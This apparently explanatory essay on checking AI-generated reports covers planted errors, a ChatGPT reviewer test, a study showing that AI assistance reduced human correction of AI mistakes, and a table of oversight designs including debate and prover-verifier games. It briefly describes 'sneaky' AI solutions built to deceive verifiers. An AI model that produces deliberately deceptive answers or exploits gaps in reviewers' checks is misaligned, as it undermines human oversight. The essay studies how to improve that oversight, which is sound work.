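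Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a set of AI reports, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real errors. If the two kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewers also caught 75% of the real errors, so there were 40 in total and 10 remain. But if real errors are harder to find and the reviewers caught only half of them, there were 60 in total and 30 remain.

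Planted errors may well be easier to find than real ones. To score the test, the editor has to know that each planted claim is false, so planted errors come from the part of the output that somebody can check, which is another case of verification bias. A planted error also tends to clash with the text around it. If an editor changes last year's revenue from $50 million to $80 million, the growth rate in the next sentence no longer fits. When an AI tool gets the revenue wrong, it may calculate the growth rate from the wrong figure and then explain that rate, so the text stays consistent.

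The result also depends on which errors the editor plants. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed some planted defects far more often than others. The editor can therefore learn little from an overall catch rate unless the planted errors resemble the real ones in type and difficulty, and include omissions.

In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) tested the free version of ChatGPT as a reviewer by giving it a chemistry student's results with one of five planted errors at a time. ChatGPT found three of the errors on its own, and the other two only after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. One of those two was an error in the scale of the experiment. ChatGPT had first built a consistent calculation around the wrong amount, and even after noticing the problem, it kept a conclusion that no longer followed. A test should therefore count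 detection and correction separately.

ChatGPT also raised unfounded doubts about a version with no errors. Tests need some clean drafts because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error. Lavinda's figures come from one conversation per error, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how good ChatGPT is as a reviewer.

An AI model can generate planted errors of varying difficulty. In the prover-verifier game, the sneaky solutions from early rounds often had several obvious mistakes, while later solutions had subtler ones. Contractors were less accurate at judging the later solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of their human study had design flaws. An organisation would still have to check a random sample of its finished reports in full to learn which level of difficulty matches real errors.

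### AI help that reduces corrections

Reviewers could also use AI to help them find errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model had lied. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. For each question, three people answered without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three as that group's answer.

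Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Gemini split the question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. The researchers also had each model answer the questions alone, so they could see how people did when the model was right and when it was wrong.

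| | People's overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Correct human answers per 100 questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 12.7 |
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 7.1 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 13.2 |
| Gemini's smaller tasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 8.0 |

(The last column counts all questions, and its figures for people with help follow from the other results.)

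With Gemini's help, people were right more often overall because they agreed with it more often when it was right, but they corrected about 40% fewer of its errors. The gain in accuracy doesn't help someone who already has Gemini's answer and wants a person to catch its mistakes. On unsafe agent plans, people judged 89.7% correctly without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's tasks.

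People seldom disagreed with the AI, although both kinds of help were meant to leave room for it. On a set of questions about lying, people could not see which suggestion Sonnet preferred. When its preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion chose the right one. On a set of questions about cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller tasks, so people mostly reviewed its work.

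The comparison does not prove that the help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues describe it as observational, and the models that answered by themselves could search the web on some questions, while the assistants could not. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the study can't separate the effects of method and model, though the drop was large with both kinds of help.

An alternative is to keep people's answers independent and choose between them and the AI's answers afterwards. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and unassisted people would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried many rules based on how confident each side was, but even the best rule for each combination of data and method averaged 0.3 points worse than using only the more accurate side's answers.

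Giving people evidence instead of an answer may work better. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment with links to sources also suggests this. People could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Neither approach can help with claims that have no evidence to show.

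### Which effect each design addresses

| Design | Effect it addresses | How it could help | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Adaptation | Makes the reward for a shortcut less steady | Qualities that no criterion names |
| Negative-only policy optimization | Adaptation | Gives wrong answers no reward for passing | Errors that never cause a failed check |
| Prover-verifier games | Composition and adaptation | Make answers easier to check and train the verifier on deliberate deceptions | Subjects without known answers, unless the training carries over |
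| Probabilistically checkable proofs | Composition and selection | Let a few random reads test the whole proof | Claims without formal rules |
| Spot checks of robust tasks | Composition and selection | Let a small sample of judgements test the result | Results that depend on one or a few judgements |
| Debate | Composition | Directs the judge to the disputed step | Mistakes that both models make |
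| Planted errors | Composition | Measure which errors reviewers leave in | Errors that nobody can identify |
| AI help for reviewers | Composition | Could bring more errors within reviewers' reach, though the tested versions reduced corrections | Claims for which no evidence exists |
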